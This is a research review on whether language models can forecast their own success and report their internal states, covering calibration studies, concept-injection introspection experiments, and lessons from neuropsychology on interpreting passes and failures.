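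The most difficult forecasts so far concern problems that nobody had solved. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The researchers removed those that were badly stated or already solved, which left 87. The model predicted that it would settle 62% of these, but it settled nine, or 10%.

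| Stated chance | Problems | Settled | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The model's errors would have been smaller on average if it had forecast 50% every time. But its ranking score was 71%, the same as the pupil's, so a mathematician could have used the forecasts to choose where to start. The score is imprecise because it depends on only nine successes, and some of the problems were closely related.

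The way the model chose the problems probably makes it look more overconfident than it is. Anyone who picks the tasks that look easiest from a large field will include many whose difficulty they have underestimated. Khaitan and colleagues also found that the model repeatedly mistook a promising simplification of a problem for a nearly complete proof. Its only 90% forecast was for a problem that it reduced to a set of inequalities but could not finish.

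### Do the forecasts depend on the task?

A model may give a similar forecast whatever the task. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a leading openly available model, with two small models on long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. For one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Across two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 to 15 percentage points and the small models by 22 to 41.

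A fixed guess can even look like good calibration. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports preliminary experiments in which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted how long they would need to rebuild existing programs. Opus predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5. Neither model's forecasts varied much with the time a task actually took, so Opus looked much better calibrated only because it happened to work for about as long as it usually guessed.

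Models can overestimate or underestimate their own work. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models to score their finished programs out of 100, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were in the mid-90s for some programs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5's estimates were usually too low, for example 86% for programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. On one task, both models estimated around 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%. Any fixed correction for overconfidence would therefore have to differ between models, and would still miss large errors like those on that task.

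### Describing a habit that nobody named

Fine-tuning allows a different check, because researchers know what they have just taught the model. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a tendency, without naming it, and then asked the models about themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on insecure code that could then state "The code I write is insecure", although its training included no such descriptions.

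A model trained on insecure programs could truthfully say that its code is insecure without having examined its own habits. The training might make it more likely to mention insecurity in any answer about code. To rule this out, researchers can compare what the model says about its own code with what it says about other people's code, and with what a copy trained on secure code says about its own.

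Models' ability to describe behaviours they have learned may have a simple cause. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Wang and colleagues (2025) found models could sometimes still describe a learned behaviour when fine-tuning had only added one fixed set of numbers to their internal activity. The same addition might produce both the behaviour and the description.

In this kind of experiment, a model's self-report fails if its behaviour has changed but its description of itself has not. Poor elicitation could easily cause this failure. A chatbot asked about the code it writes may repeat a stock description of a careful assistant, and a differently worded question might get a better answer.

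### Stating a function and running it backwards

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) provides the clearest test of whether a model can both apply what it has learned and report it. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on short pieces of Python code, each showing one input and output of an unknown function with a meaningless name such as "rkadzu". For a function that adds 14, one piece of code might show that 5 gives 19 and another that 30 gives 44. The training data covered 19 functions and contained no description of what any of them did.

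The researchers then tested the model with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. It had to:

- define a function, for example as "x + 14";
- work backwards, for example from 19 to 5;
- combine a function with other operations.

The model did better than the baselines on these tasks. The training included some examples of adding and combining functions, so the definitions and the backward calculations are better evidence of transfer.

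A model might give "x + 14" by luck, because it is a plausible answer to any question of this kind. Treutlein and colleagues therefore measured how often the model gave the same definition for the other names. A random choice among the 19 definitions would have been right about 5% of the time.

Unlike Reber's students, these models could state a rule they had learned from examples. But the rule was easier to state, because "add 14" is a familiar operation with a short name. The models also failed to learn some of the functions.

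In this test, a model fails to report what it has learned if it gives the right outputs but the wrong definition. The form of the question could cause this failure. The researchers wrote most of their training examples and some of their questions as Python code because that had worked better in early trials.

Another of their experiments showed the opposite gap. The model learned only the distances between an unnamed "City 50337" and cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. It could then often say that the city was Paris and answer questions about the food there. But it estimated distances less accurately for cities close to Paris, probably because its training had included no such short distances. Someone who looked only at those estimates would have underestimated what the model had worked out.

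### Could an outsider predict as well?

A model that describes itself correctly may know no more than a well-informed outsider. *Privileged access* is self-knowledge that an outsider with the same public evidence would lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behaviour.

A model can predict its own success well without privileged access to its own workings. Some tasks are hard for almost every model, so an outsider who recognises them can also predict failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a prediction score pooled over many tasks mixes real foresight with differences in task difficulty.

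To test whether a model has special information about its own abilities, researchers usually check whether a second model can predict the first model's performance just as well. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B predicted which of Llama3-70B's answers were correct better than Llama did. The comparison was unfair because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. But when the researchers asked for predictions from the questions alone, they still found little evidence that a model can predict its own correctness better than another model can.

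Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found the opposite with simpler predictions. They asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, if a model would continue "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd", it should reply "i" when asked for the second character of its answer.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 70B on examples of its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. In another experiment, the researchers changed a model's behaviour through further training that didn't describe the change. The model's predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour.

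Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate itself, by starting to work out its answer internally and reading off its second letter. GPT-4o can't do that for Llama. This gives a model an advantage over an outsider, but it could have that advantage without knowing anything about how the model works. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) describes the effect as small and limited to short tasks. Binder and colleagues could not get models to predict longer outputs, such as stories.

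In this test, self-prediction counts as a failure if it is no more accurate than always naming the most common answer. For example, a model that continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time must predict whether its number will be even with more than 80% accuracy. Before fine-tuning, the models did no better than this baseline overall. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The earlier test may have failed to elicit an ability the models already had, or fine-tuning may have created it.

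More recent evidence for privileged access comes from models' explanations of their own answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well a model's explanation of one answer helps to predict its other answers, then substituted an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. Some models may have benefited from their written reasoning, which the other models could not see, but the Gemma 3 models also had an advantage, and they don't produce such reasoning.

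Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), by contrast, found no advantage in a test of grammar. They compared models' stated judgements about sentences with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. Van Duijn and colleagues report that a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models, which counts as a failure in this design.

The way the models were prompted may have contributed, because Hu and Frank had already found that prompts can hide what a model knows about grammar. Two models that have learned nearly the same English would also be hard to tell apart in this way. But if a model had good access to its own probabilities, a poorly worded question should reduce its advantage, not eliminate it.

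### Can a model report its own temperature?

The sharpest disagreement about what should count as introspection concerns the *temperature*, *T*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 80% and another 20% when *T* is 1. When *T* is 0.5, the probabilities become 94% and 6%, and when *T* is 2, they become 67% and 33%. Text written at a high temperature therefore contains more surprising words.

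Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. Their definition excludes Gemini's claim that it had read a poem it wrote about elephants aloud several times. Gemini couldn't have done so, and was probably imitating the way people describe writing.

Comșa and Shanahan count some reports of temperature as introspection. When they asked Gemini directly for its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and answered "high". The temperature had affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer. They chose these examples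 to illustrate a concept and did not measure how often such answers are right.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with a thought experiment. A researcher takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he reads it and says he has a fever, his report is accurate and his fever helped to cause it, but he has not introspected. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

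In their experiments, four GPT and Gemini models wrote a factual, an ordinary or a "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Other models shown the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature as accurately as the model that had written the sentence, and no model did better than chance.

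These reports were only as accurate as chance, so they don't reliably meet even the lighter definition, which also requires accuracy. However, the requests for crazy and factual sentences were meant to mislead the models, and accuracy might be higher with ordinary sentences alone. A better question might also help, as it did with Gemini, but an outsider could probably use the same clues in the text.

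Temperature is also a poor test of privileged access. The software applies it after the model has calculated its probabilities, so the model can learn about it only from the words already chosen. The model might still have an advantage if it could detect how low a probability it had given those words, but these experiments give no sign that it can. The result therefore doesn't contradict the one for Llama, which had extra training and had to predict something that its own processing determines. Song and colleagues accept that larger, fine-tuned models may have some privileged access.

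Comșa and Shanahan can answer the thermometer example by pointing to theories that people also work out their own states much as they work out other people's. If those theories are right, the stricter definition may exclude some of what we call introspection in people. That definition is still more useful for deciding whether to rely on a model's word, because a report that any outsider could make adds nothing to an outside test. But researchers can never compare a model with every possible outsider, so Llama's success shows only that it had information that the models they trained to predict it lacked.

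## Can a model report what is happening inside it?

Researchers can also ask a model how it reached an answer and compare its reply with the computation they find inside it. When Anthropic did this with arithmetic in 2025, a Claude model reported using the schoolbook method, but it had computed the answer differently. The model could have learned its explanation from training text.

Even a correct explanation may come from training text. For example, a model can correctly describe itself as a language model without examining itself. Researchers therefore change something inside the model without changing its input text, and check whether its report changes too.

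### Planting a concept

As a model processes text, it calculates a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word and revises the list in a series of steps called *layers*. These numbers are the model's *activations*. They depend on the text, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed the activations of Anthropic's Claude models by a method called *concept injection*:

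1. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", he gave the model the request "Tell me about dust" and recorded its activations at one layer just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for many other words, which removed what all such requests have in common.
2. In a new conversation, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on some trials.
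3. He multiplied the dust pattern by a chosen strength and added it to the activations at the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. Nothing in the text mentioned dust. On control trials he left this step out.
4. He asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

In one trial, Lindsey injected the pattern for text in capital letters into Claude Opus 4.1. The model replied that it noticed an injected thought, which it connected with loudness or shouting.

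Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not work out the answer by reading its own earlier words, for example by noticing that it keeps mentioning dust. Finally, the model must register the state internally before reporting it.

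The fourth and last criterion excludes answers that only look like self-knowledge. Suppose someone asks a model what it is thinking about while steering it toward the word "love". The model may begin with "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because that word has become the most likely one. Lindsey instead asks the model whether it detects an injected thought at all, because a pattern representing dust has no obvious reason to produce a "yes". He accepts that a correct answer is only indirect evidence that the model meets the criterion. None of the criteria requires the model to have experiences, and he leaves open whether it does.

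### How often does it work?

Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The public Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials, but that is too few trials to rule out a true rate of up to about 3%.

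At low strengths, the model usually did not detect the injected concept. At high strengths, the concept dominated its output. After an injection of "dust", for example, the output claimed that there was a faint speck of dust. Sometimes the model's denial mentioned the concept. After an injection of "ocean", its response was that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm.

The ability also depended on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, it answered yes on 42% of 50 trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Only two of the replies suggested it had recognised the injected concept.

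Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but among the other models, more capable ones were not consistently better. Models not yet trained to be assistants raised so many false alarms that they did no better than chance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found the same in Gemma3-27B, an openly available model. Before assistant training, it claimed to detect an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one.

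The developers of another open model, OLMo, publish versions from each stage of training, so the researchers could see when its false alarms fell. The rate dropped to nearly zero only after the model trained on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Training on good answers alone did not have this effect.

### Could an injection just make the model say yes?

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often.

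Results differed in smaller models. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) both report that injections increased "yes" answers to control questions just as much, which was enough to explain the models' apparent success. The second study notes that the problem may not arise in models as large as Claude Opus 4.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They found little bias toward answering yes on ordinary questions, but more on questions that resembled the one about injected thoughts. In one setting, injections made Qwen say on 29% of trials that it had hands it could feel, and on 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so bias probably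 explains some of its positive answers but not all.

A better test does without "yes" altogether. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave three small models a prompt with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". Someone who guessed among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. The researchers scored only the first word of the reply, so the model couldn't use its own text as a clue. These are average results for six ways of labelling the words:

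| Model | Found the right word after an injection | Answered "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These figures are probably too high for a typical concept, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts on which each model had done best in earlier trials. Llama was also unreliable when its labels were digits in random order, correctly answering "none" on only 13% of the trials without an injection. But a general tendency to say yes wouldn't help a model choose the right word out of ten.

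The size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the models' answers. When the researchers injected random patterns of the same size, the models found the right word less often than they would have by chance. In Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 detected random patterns only when they were much stronger, and then on 9 of 100 trials.

### Noticing without naming

A model can detect an injection without naming it. Detecting means reporting an injection more often when there is one than when there isn't, and naming means giving the right concept. Lindsey's 20% figure requires both. Lederman and Mahowald scored the two separately for 821 concepts. At its best layer, Llama detected 31.7% of injections and named 12.9%, about four in ten of those it detected.

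When Qwen named a wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, then guess a common, concrete word.

They also point out that the wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concepts. That is weak evidence, because their scoring counted closely related words as correct, so most of the remaining answers had to be unrelated. The number of wrong guesses that were "apple" is more convincing, since a model with some idea of the concept should make different mistakes for "trumpets" and "blood".

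Other experiments changed naming more than noticing. In one, the researchers edited the conversation so the model seemed to have already said the concept word, such as "Bread" instead of "Ok". This raised Qwen's naming rate by up to 17.7 percentage points and its noticing rate by up to 11.4. In another, they stopped the injection before the reply began. Qwen still noticed almost as many injections, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in a later layer.

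Correct names also came later in Qwen's replies. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words on average, and correct ones after 15 to 43, depending on the layer. If the model had identified the concept when it detected the injection, it should have been able to name the concept straight away. The delay suggests that the injected pattern gradually made the model more likely to produce the right word.

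*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measured naming separately from detection in Gemma3-27B by starting the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, then letting the model supply the concept. Injections in the middle layers were the easiest to detect, but naming improved when the injection was in a later layer.

The researchers also found a group of internal features that normally push the model towards "no". An injection weakens these features, which allows the model to say yes. When they restored the features to their normal levels during an injection, noticing fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, while naming fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

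### Are these models like patients with extinction?

Patients with extinction can compare objects that they cannot name. This resembles a model noticing an injection without being able to name the concept, but in both cases the two tasks differ in difficulty. A yes-or-no answer about whether there was an injection carries at most one bit of information, while picking the right concept out of 821 requires nearly ten. A model with only a vague impression of the concept could therefore notice the injection and still wrongly name it as "apple".

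A random guess is also far more likely to be right on a yes-or-no question than when choosing among 821 concepts. Farah and colleagues dealt with these problems by offering patients two possible answers. Researchers could do the same by injecting "bread" and asking the model whether the thought was about bread or volcanoes. They could compare its accuracy with how often it picks the injected sentence out of two. But the bread pattern makes the model more likely to say "bread" whatever the question is, a bias Farah's patients did not have, so the model might choose correctly without recognising anything.

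An experiment in *Latent Introspection* (2026) avoids part of this problem by injecting the concept only during an earlier part of the conversation. According to Lederman and Mahowald, the information the model had stored still distinguished the injected concept from others on a list after the injection stopped. They argue, however, that the process that produces the model's report may have no access to this information.

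By itself, the gap between noticing and naming is therefore no better evidence than the same gap in patients was before Farah's experiment. The results from Gemma are stronger evidence, because moving the injection to a later layer made noticing worse and naming better. As with the patients DF and RV, a difference in difficulty can't easily explain results that go in opposite directions. But Gemma's naming may have improved partly because a late injection affects the output word more directly.

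### Does the model have direct access to the change?

A model that correctly reports an injected thought may have inferred it from something else. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by having Qwen read a conversation between a researcher and another AI model and say whether the other model had an injected thought. They injected the thought into Qwen itself, so Qwen had no evidence about the other model. At many layers, Qwen said yes about the other model as often as it had about itself.

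At some early layers, however, Qwen answered yes much more often about itself than about the other model. In an earlier version of their paper, the researchers took this as evidence of direct access, but they then noticed that the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they used an equally long prompt about Qwen itself, it rarely reported injections at those layers either. With a short prompt about another model, the difference shrank but often didn't disappear. They are now less confident about direct access because the result depends so much on the wording.

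In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspect that the models detect anything unusual, whether or not it comes from an injection. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed the usual test, often described these trials as injections.

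The researchers then added "manipulation through the text" as a third possible answer. Llama still mostly chose injection and did little better than chance, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. These models therefore don't reliably identify what caused their unusual state. Singh and colleagues accept that the models may still have some access to the state, because a system could monitor its own states without identifying their causes, just as people often can't say what put them in a bad mood.

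Zou and colleagues count anomaly detection as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't simply translate that change into words. Singh and colleagues also want evidence that the model represents something *about* its own state. They give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeds a threshold. Such a program could be very reliable without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

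Few people would think the program was conscious. Whether a system can report a state is a different question from whether it experiences that state. Lederman and Mahowald mention a theory on which a state is conscious if the system has a suitable thought about it, but they take no position on whether their results show such thoughts. None of these experiments tests the theory or could settle whether a model has experiences.

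Another of Lindsey's experiments is better evidence that a model can use information about its own earlier activity. He inserted the word "bread" into one of Opus 4.1's replies, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When he also injected the activation pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as its own. The visible text was the same both times, so the model must have used its earlier activations. But it had not chosen the word in either case, which shows that a report can draw on internal activity and still be false.

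### When a model reports nothing

If a model reports no injection, it may lack the information, or something may prevent it from reporting what it has. Models often learn in training to deny having thoughts or feelings. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* removed the internal pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests. The model then detected 63.8% of injections, up from 10.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

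In signal detection theory, 63.8% correct detections and 7.3% false alarms correspond to a sensitivity, d′, of about 1.8. If the model had the same sensitivity but a criterion strict enough to lower correct detections to 10.8%, it would raise a false alarm on about one control trial in a thousand, which is hard to tell from none. The lower detection rate may therefore reflect a much stricter criterion for reporting injections rather than a poorer ability to detect them, as Campion, Latto and Smith suggested about patients with blindsight.

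Information in the prompt can have a similar effect. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a Qwen model tested in *Latent Introspection* reported 0.3% of earlier injections by default, but 39.9% when the prompt contained accurate information about how introspection might work in such models.

In Zou and colleagues' ten-word test, one group of internal components affected whether the model reported any position, and another helped determine which position it reported. When the researchers restored the first group to its state without an injection, the model tended to answer "none" even though the second group still carried information about the position. A model can thus contain the information needed for a correct report without reporting it.

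Ordinary instructions can also suppress reports. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, took this idea from experiments on people. In one, 83% of radiologists searching for small lumps in a chest scan failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added.

Shin wrote 64 descriptions of medical scans that each mentioned a lump in the lung and a separate, dangerous finding, such as trapped air pressing on the heart and lungs. When the prompt asked for all important findings, the four models reported the dangerous one almost every time. They did so much less often when the prompt asked for a detailed assessment of the lump:

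| Model | Reported the dangerous finding when asked about the lump |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

When the prompt told the models to report only the lump, none of them ever mentioned the other finding. That result shows little more than that they followed the instruction. Their responses to the request for a detailed assessment are more worrying because that request didn't forbid anything, and a doctor might well make it.

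In a second experiment, Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to pictures of chests. GPT-4o never mentioned the star when asked to count pairs of ribs, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything in the picture.

The comparison with an open request is needed to show that the model could have reported each finding. Without it, a researcher might have concluded from the answers about lumps or ribs that the models had missed the danger or couldn't see the star. But Shin examined only what the models wrote, not their activations. GPT-4o may have registered the star while counting ribs and left it out of its answer, or it may not have registered it at all.

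When a model leaves something out of its answer to a narrow question, that is poor evidence that it can't report it. Researchers should at least ask an open question about the same material before drawing that conclusion. Shin tested this safeguard in 24 scenarios, and a second, separate check with an open question recovered every finding that the first answer had left out.

### Training models to report internal states

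Training can make reports of injections much more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes work by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to detect injections. Their best results were 95.5% accuracy at noticing injections and 71.2% at naming concepts absent from the training, with no false alarms. However, the fine-tuned models became worse at refusing requests they should refuse.

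*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* changed much less, training only a single fixed pattern that was added to Gemma's activations on every trial. Gemma then noticed new concepts about 75 percentage points more often, again without false alarms. The same layers remained important, so the paper suggests that the pattern mainly strengthened an existing ability. But the pattern was trained on exactly the kind of answers the test required, so some of the improvement may be new learning.

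Nobody injects concepts into a model during normal use, so a model that reports injections well may be no better at reporting its ordinary states. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) therefore trained models to report things that happen whenever they process text. He compares this to *proprioception*, people's sense of where their limbs are.

His main example uses models that contain many small networks called *experts*. For each word or piece of a word, each layer that has experts uses only a few of them. A typical question is which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". In one model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess would be right 0.4% of the time. Other questions ask which next word the model gave the third-highest probability, or how uncertain it was at a certain point. Researchers can check every answer against the model's computation.

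Geiping requires that the internal state exist whether or not the model reports it, that it not be visible in the text, and that the report change when the state changes, even if the text stays the same. Because training alters the model, he argues that the correct answers used in training have to come from the model as it is at that moment. If they came from an earlier version, the model could learn them only by inferring from the text what that version would have done.

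He reports that models learned several of these tasks without losing other abilities. This does not show that they could report such states before training. A trained model may also be basing its reports on learned associations, for example that "cat" usually goes to a certain expert, rather than on its own activity.

Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in another test, in which a model had to predict labels that researchers had calculated from its activations. Simple programs given only the input predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. The same check would be useful here. If a program given only the text predicts the right expert as often as the trained model does, the model's accuracy is no evidence that it has access to its own routing.

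## How should conflicting results change a claim about capability?

Qwen often detected an injected thought but called it "apple", and DF grasped blocks accurately although she could not show how wide they were. Neuropsychologists have long argued about what to conclude from results like these, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI models because it starts from the pattern of scores.

### What a dissociation rules out

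Suppose two tasks depend on the same ability, but one requires 30% of what a healthy person has and the other requires 70%. A patient who has kept 50% will pass the easier task and fail the harder one. A researcher who sees this *single dissociation* might conclude that the patient has lost one ability and kept another, when the patient has only lost half of a single ability. Farah's control for extinction, which made both tests require the same information, deals with this problem when one task is harder because of the information it requires.

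No amount of that one ability would let a patient pass the harder task and fail the easier one. Neuropsychologists therefore look for another patient with the opposite pattern, and they call the two cases together a *double dissociation*. In *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), Tim Shallice argued that they have to compare the patients with each other on each task. An invented example shows what can go wrong otherwise:

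| Patient | Ability kept | Matching pictures | Naming pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40% | 70 | 50 |
| Beth | 80% | 80 | 95 |

A single ability can produce opposite patterns in two patients. Ann is better at matching than naming, and Beth is better at naming than matching, but Beth beats Ann at both tasks because she has kept more of the same ability. A single ability can't explain the scores if each patient beats the other at one task, as DF and RV did. DF picked up irregular objects better than RV, and RV was better at telling them apart.

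In the *PotARCin* experiments, the AI model MiniMax M2.5 solved more puzzles in the usual way than Kimi K2.5, but Kimi passed all five additional tests on nearly twice as many puzzles as MiniMax. Because the two measures rank the models in opposite order, a single scale of puzzle-solving ability can't account for both results.

Conflicting results on two tasks don't necessarily mean that each task has its own part of the brain or the model. Some people with brain damage have more trouble reading abstract words, such as "justice", and others have more trouble with concrete ones, such as "brick". In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), David Plaut reproduced both patterns by damaging a neural network that had no part reserved for either kind of word.

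*Commentary on Thomas* explains how this happened. The network had learned to derive a word's meaning from its spelling. Its *feed-forward* connections carried activity from spelling towards meaning, and its *recurrent* connections let activity circulate until it settled. Plaut gave concrete words more features of meaning, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore mainly affected abstract words, while damage to the recurrent ones mainly affected concrete words.

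The double dissociation was still informative because the network did contain two sets of connections with different functions, but it would be a mistake to name those functions after the tasks that revealed them.

Random variation can produce an apparent double dissociation even when a system has only one mechanism. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network in which this happened after damage. Suppose researchers randomly damage 1,000 copies of a network, and the difference between each copy's scores on two tasks is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. About 23 copies will score at least 20 points better on one task, and about 23 will score at least 20 points better on the other. Researchers who publish only the most extreme case of each kind will seem to have found a double dissociation.

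The same thing can happen when someone compares dozens of models on dozens of benchmarks and reports the largest reversal. Choosing the two tests in advance, or repeating them with new questions, guards against this.

The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for discovering how the mind is organised, and that each case needs support from other evidence. DF's case has some of this support, including where her brain was damaged and the kind of errors she made with the T-shaped object.

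### Failing a test despite having the ability

It is as easy to read too much into a failure as into a pass. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but may just have poor control of their hands. In experiments, babies stare longer at an object that floats with nothing under it than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall.

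Removing an obstacle doesn't always reveal a hidden ability. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers brought up a chimpanzee called Nim with a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His failure to master it is much better evidence of a real limit than a chimpanzee's failure to speak.

Firestone suggests three ways to compare people and machines more fairly. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For instance, an image-recognition program may have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can usually say whatever they like. If the program calls an overturned school bus a snowplough, we should find out what people would choose from the same list.

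In language models, the obstacle is often how the question is asked. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, gave 13 models a more and a less demanding test of the same ability. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The correct price for the coat is $1.50, but $3 is a tempting answer. The more demanding test required the model to write its answer, while the less demanding one checked whether the model gave "$1.50" a higher probability than "$3".

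They also tested analogies, grammar and predicting the last word of a passage. The gap between the two kinds of test shrank as models got larger, and this trend was statistically significant for everything except problems with a tempting wrong answer, like the one about the coat. On those problems, larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer, so having to write an answer did not cause their failures. In a separate experiment with one model, the less demanding tests also revealed abilities earlier in training.

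A demanding test can therefore make a small model look further behind a large one than it is. But part of the gap may have the same cause as the gap in extinction, because choosing between two answers takes less information than producing one. The grammar results avoid this problem, since both tests covered the same sentence pairs and guessing would be right half the time in each, though the trend in those results was only just significant (p = 0.046). The models also had no training in following instructions, so the results may apply less to today's assistants.

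Models of this kind can also fail only because of the answer format. Van Duijn and colleagues note that such a model may be unable to answer a question like the one about Maxi's chocolate in the required form, yet assign a higher probability to the correct ending of the story.

### Which excuses are good ones?

Millière and Rathkopf call the mistake of always taking a failure to mean that the ability is missing *auxiliary oversight*. They describe a dispute that shows how hard this mistake can be to avoid. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Lewis and Mitchell then put the alphabet in a new order, and the models did worse.

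Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the models to count positions, which language models do badly without a tool. People also have to count, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet as they do.

This excuse holds only if counting causes the failures. Researchers can test that by giving the model a program that counts, while leaving it to find the rule and apply it to an unfamiliar alphabet. If the model succeeds, we can say that it solves these analogies in any alphabet when it has help with counting. If it still fails, the excuse no longer holds.

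An obstacle may also lie inside the model. Millière and Rathkopf describe a network that learned to add as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda and colleagues found that it had already formed a general method while memorised answers were still interfering on new sums, until later training removed those answers. Millière and Rathkopf treat this as competence that poor performance had hidden. But someone who needed correct sums before that later training could not have relied on the network, so it is clearer to say that it contained a general method but could not yet use it reliably.

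People's own errors also matter when judging a model's. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes *anthropofabulation*, a word coined by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, as scoring other creatures and machines against an inflated idea of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while excusing people's mistakes as slips. The potemkin experiments are open to this criticism because nobody gave the tasks to people.

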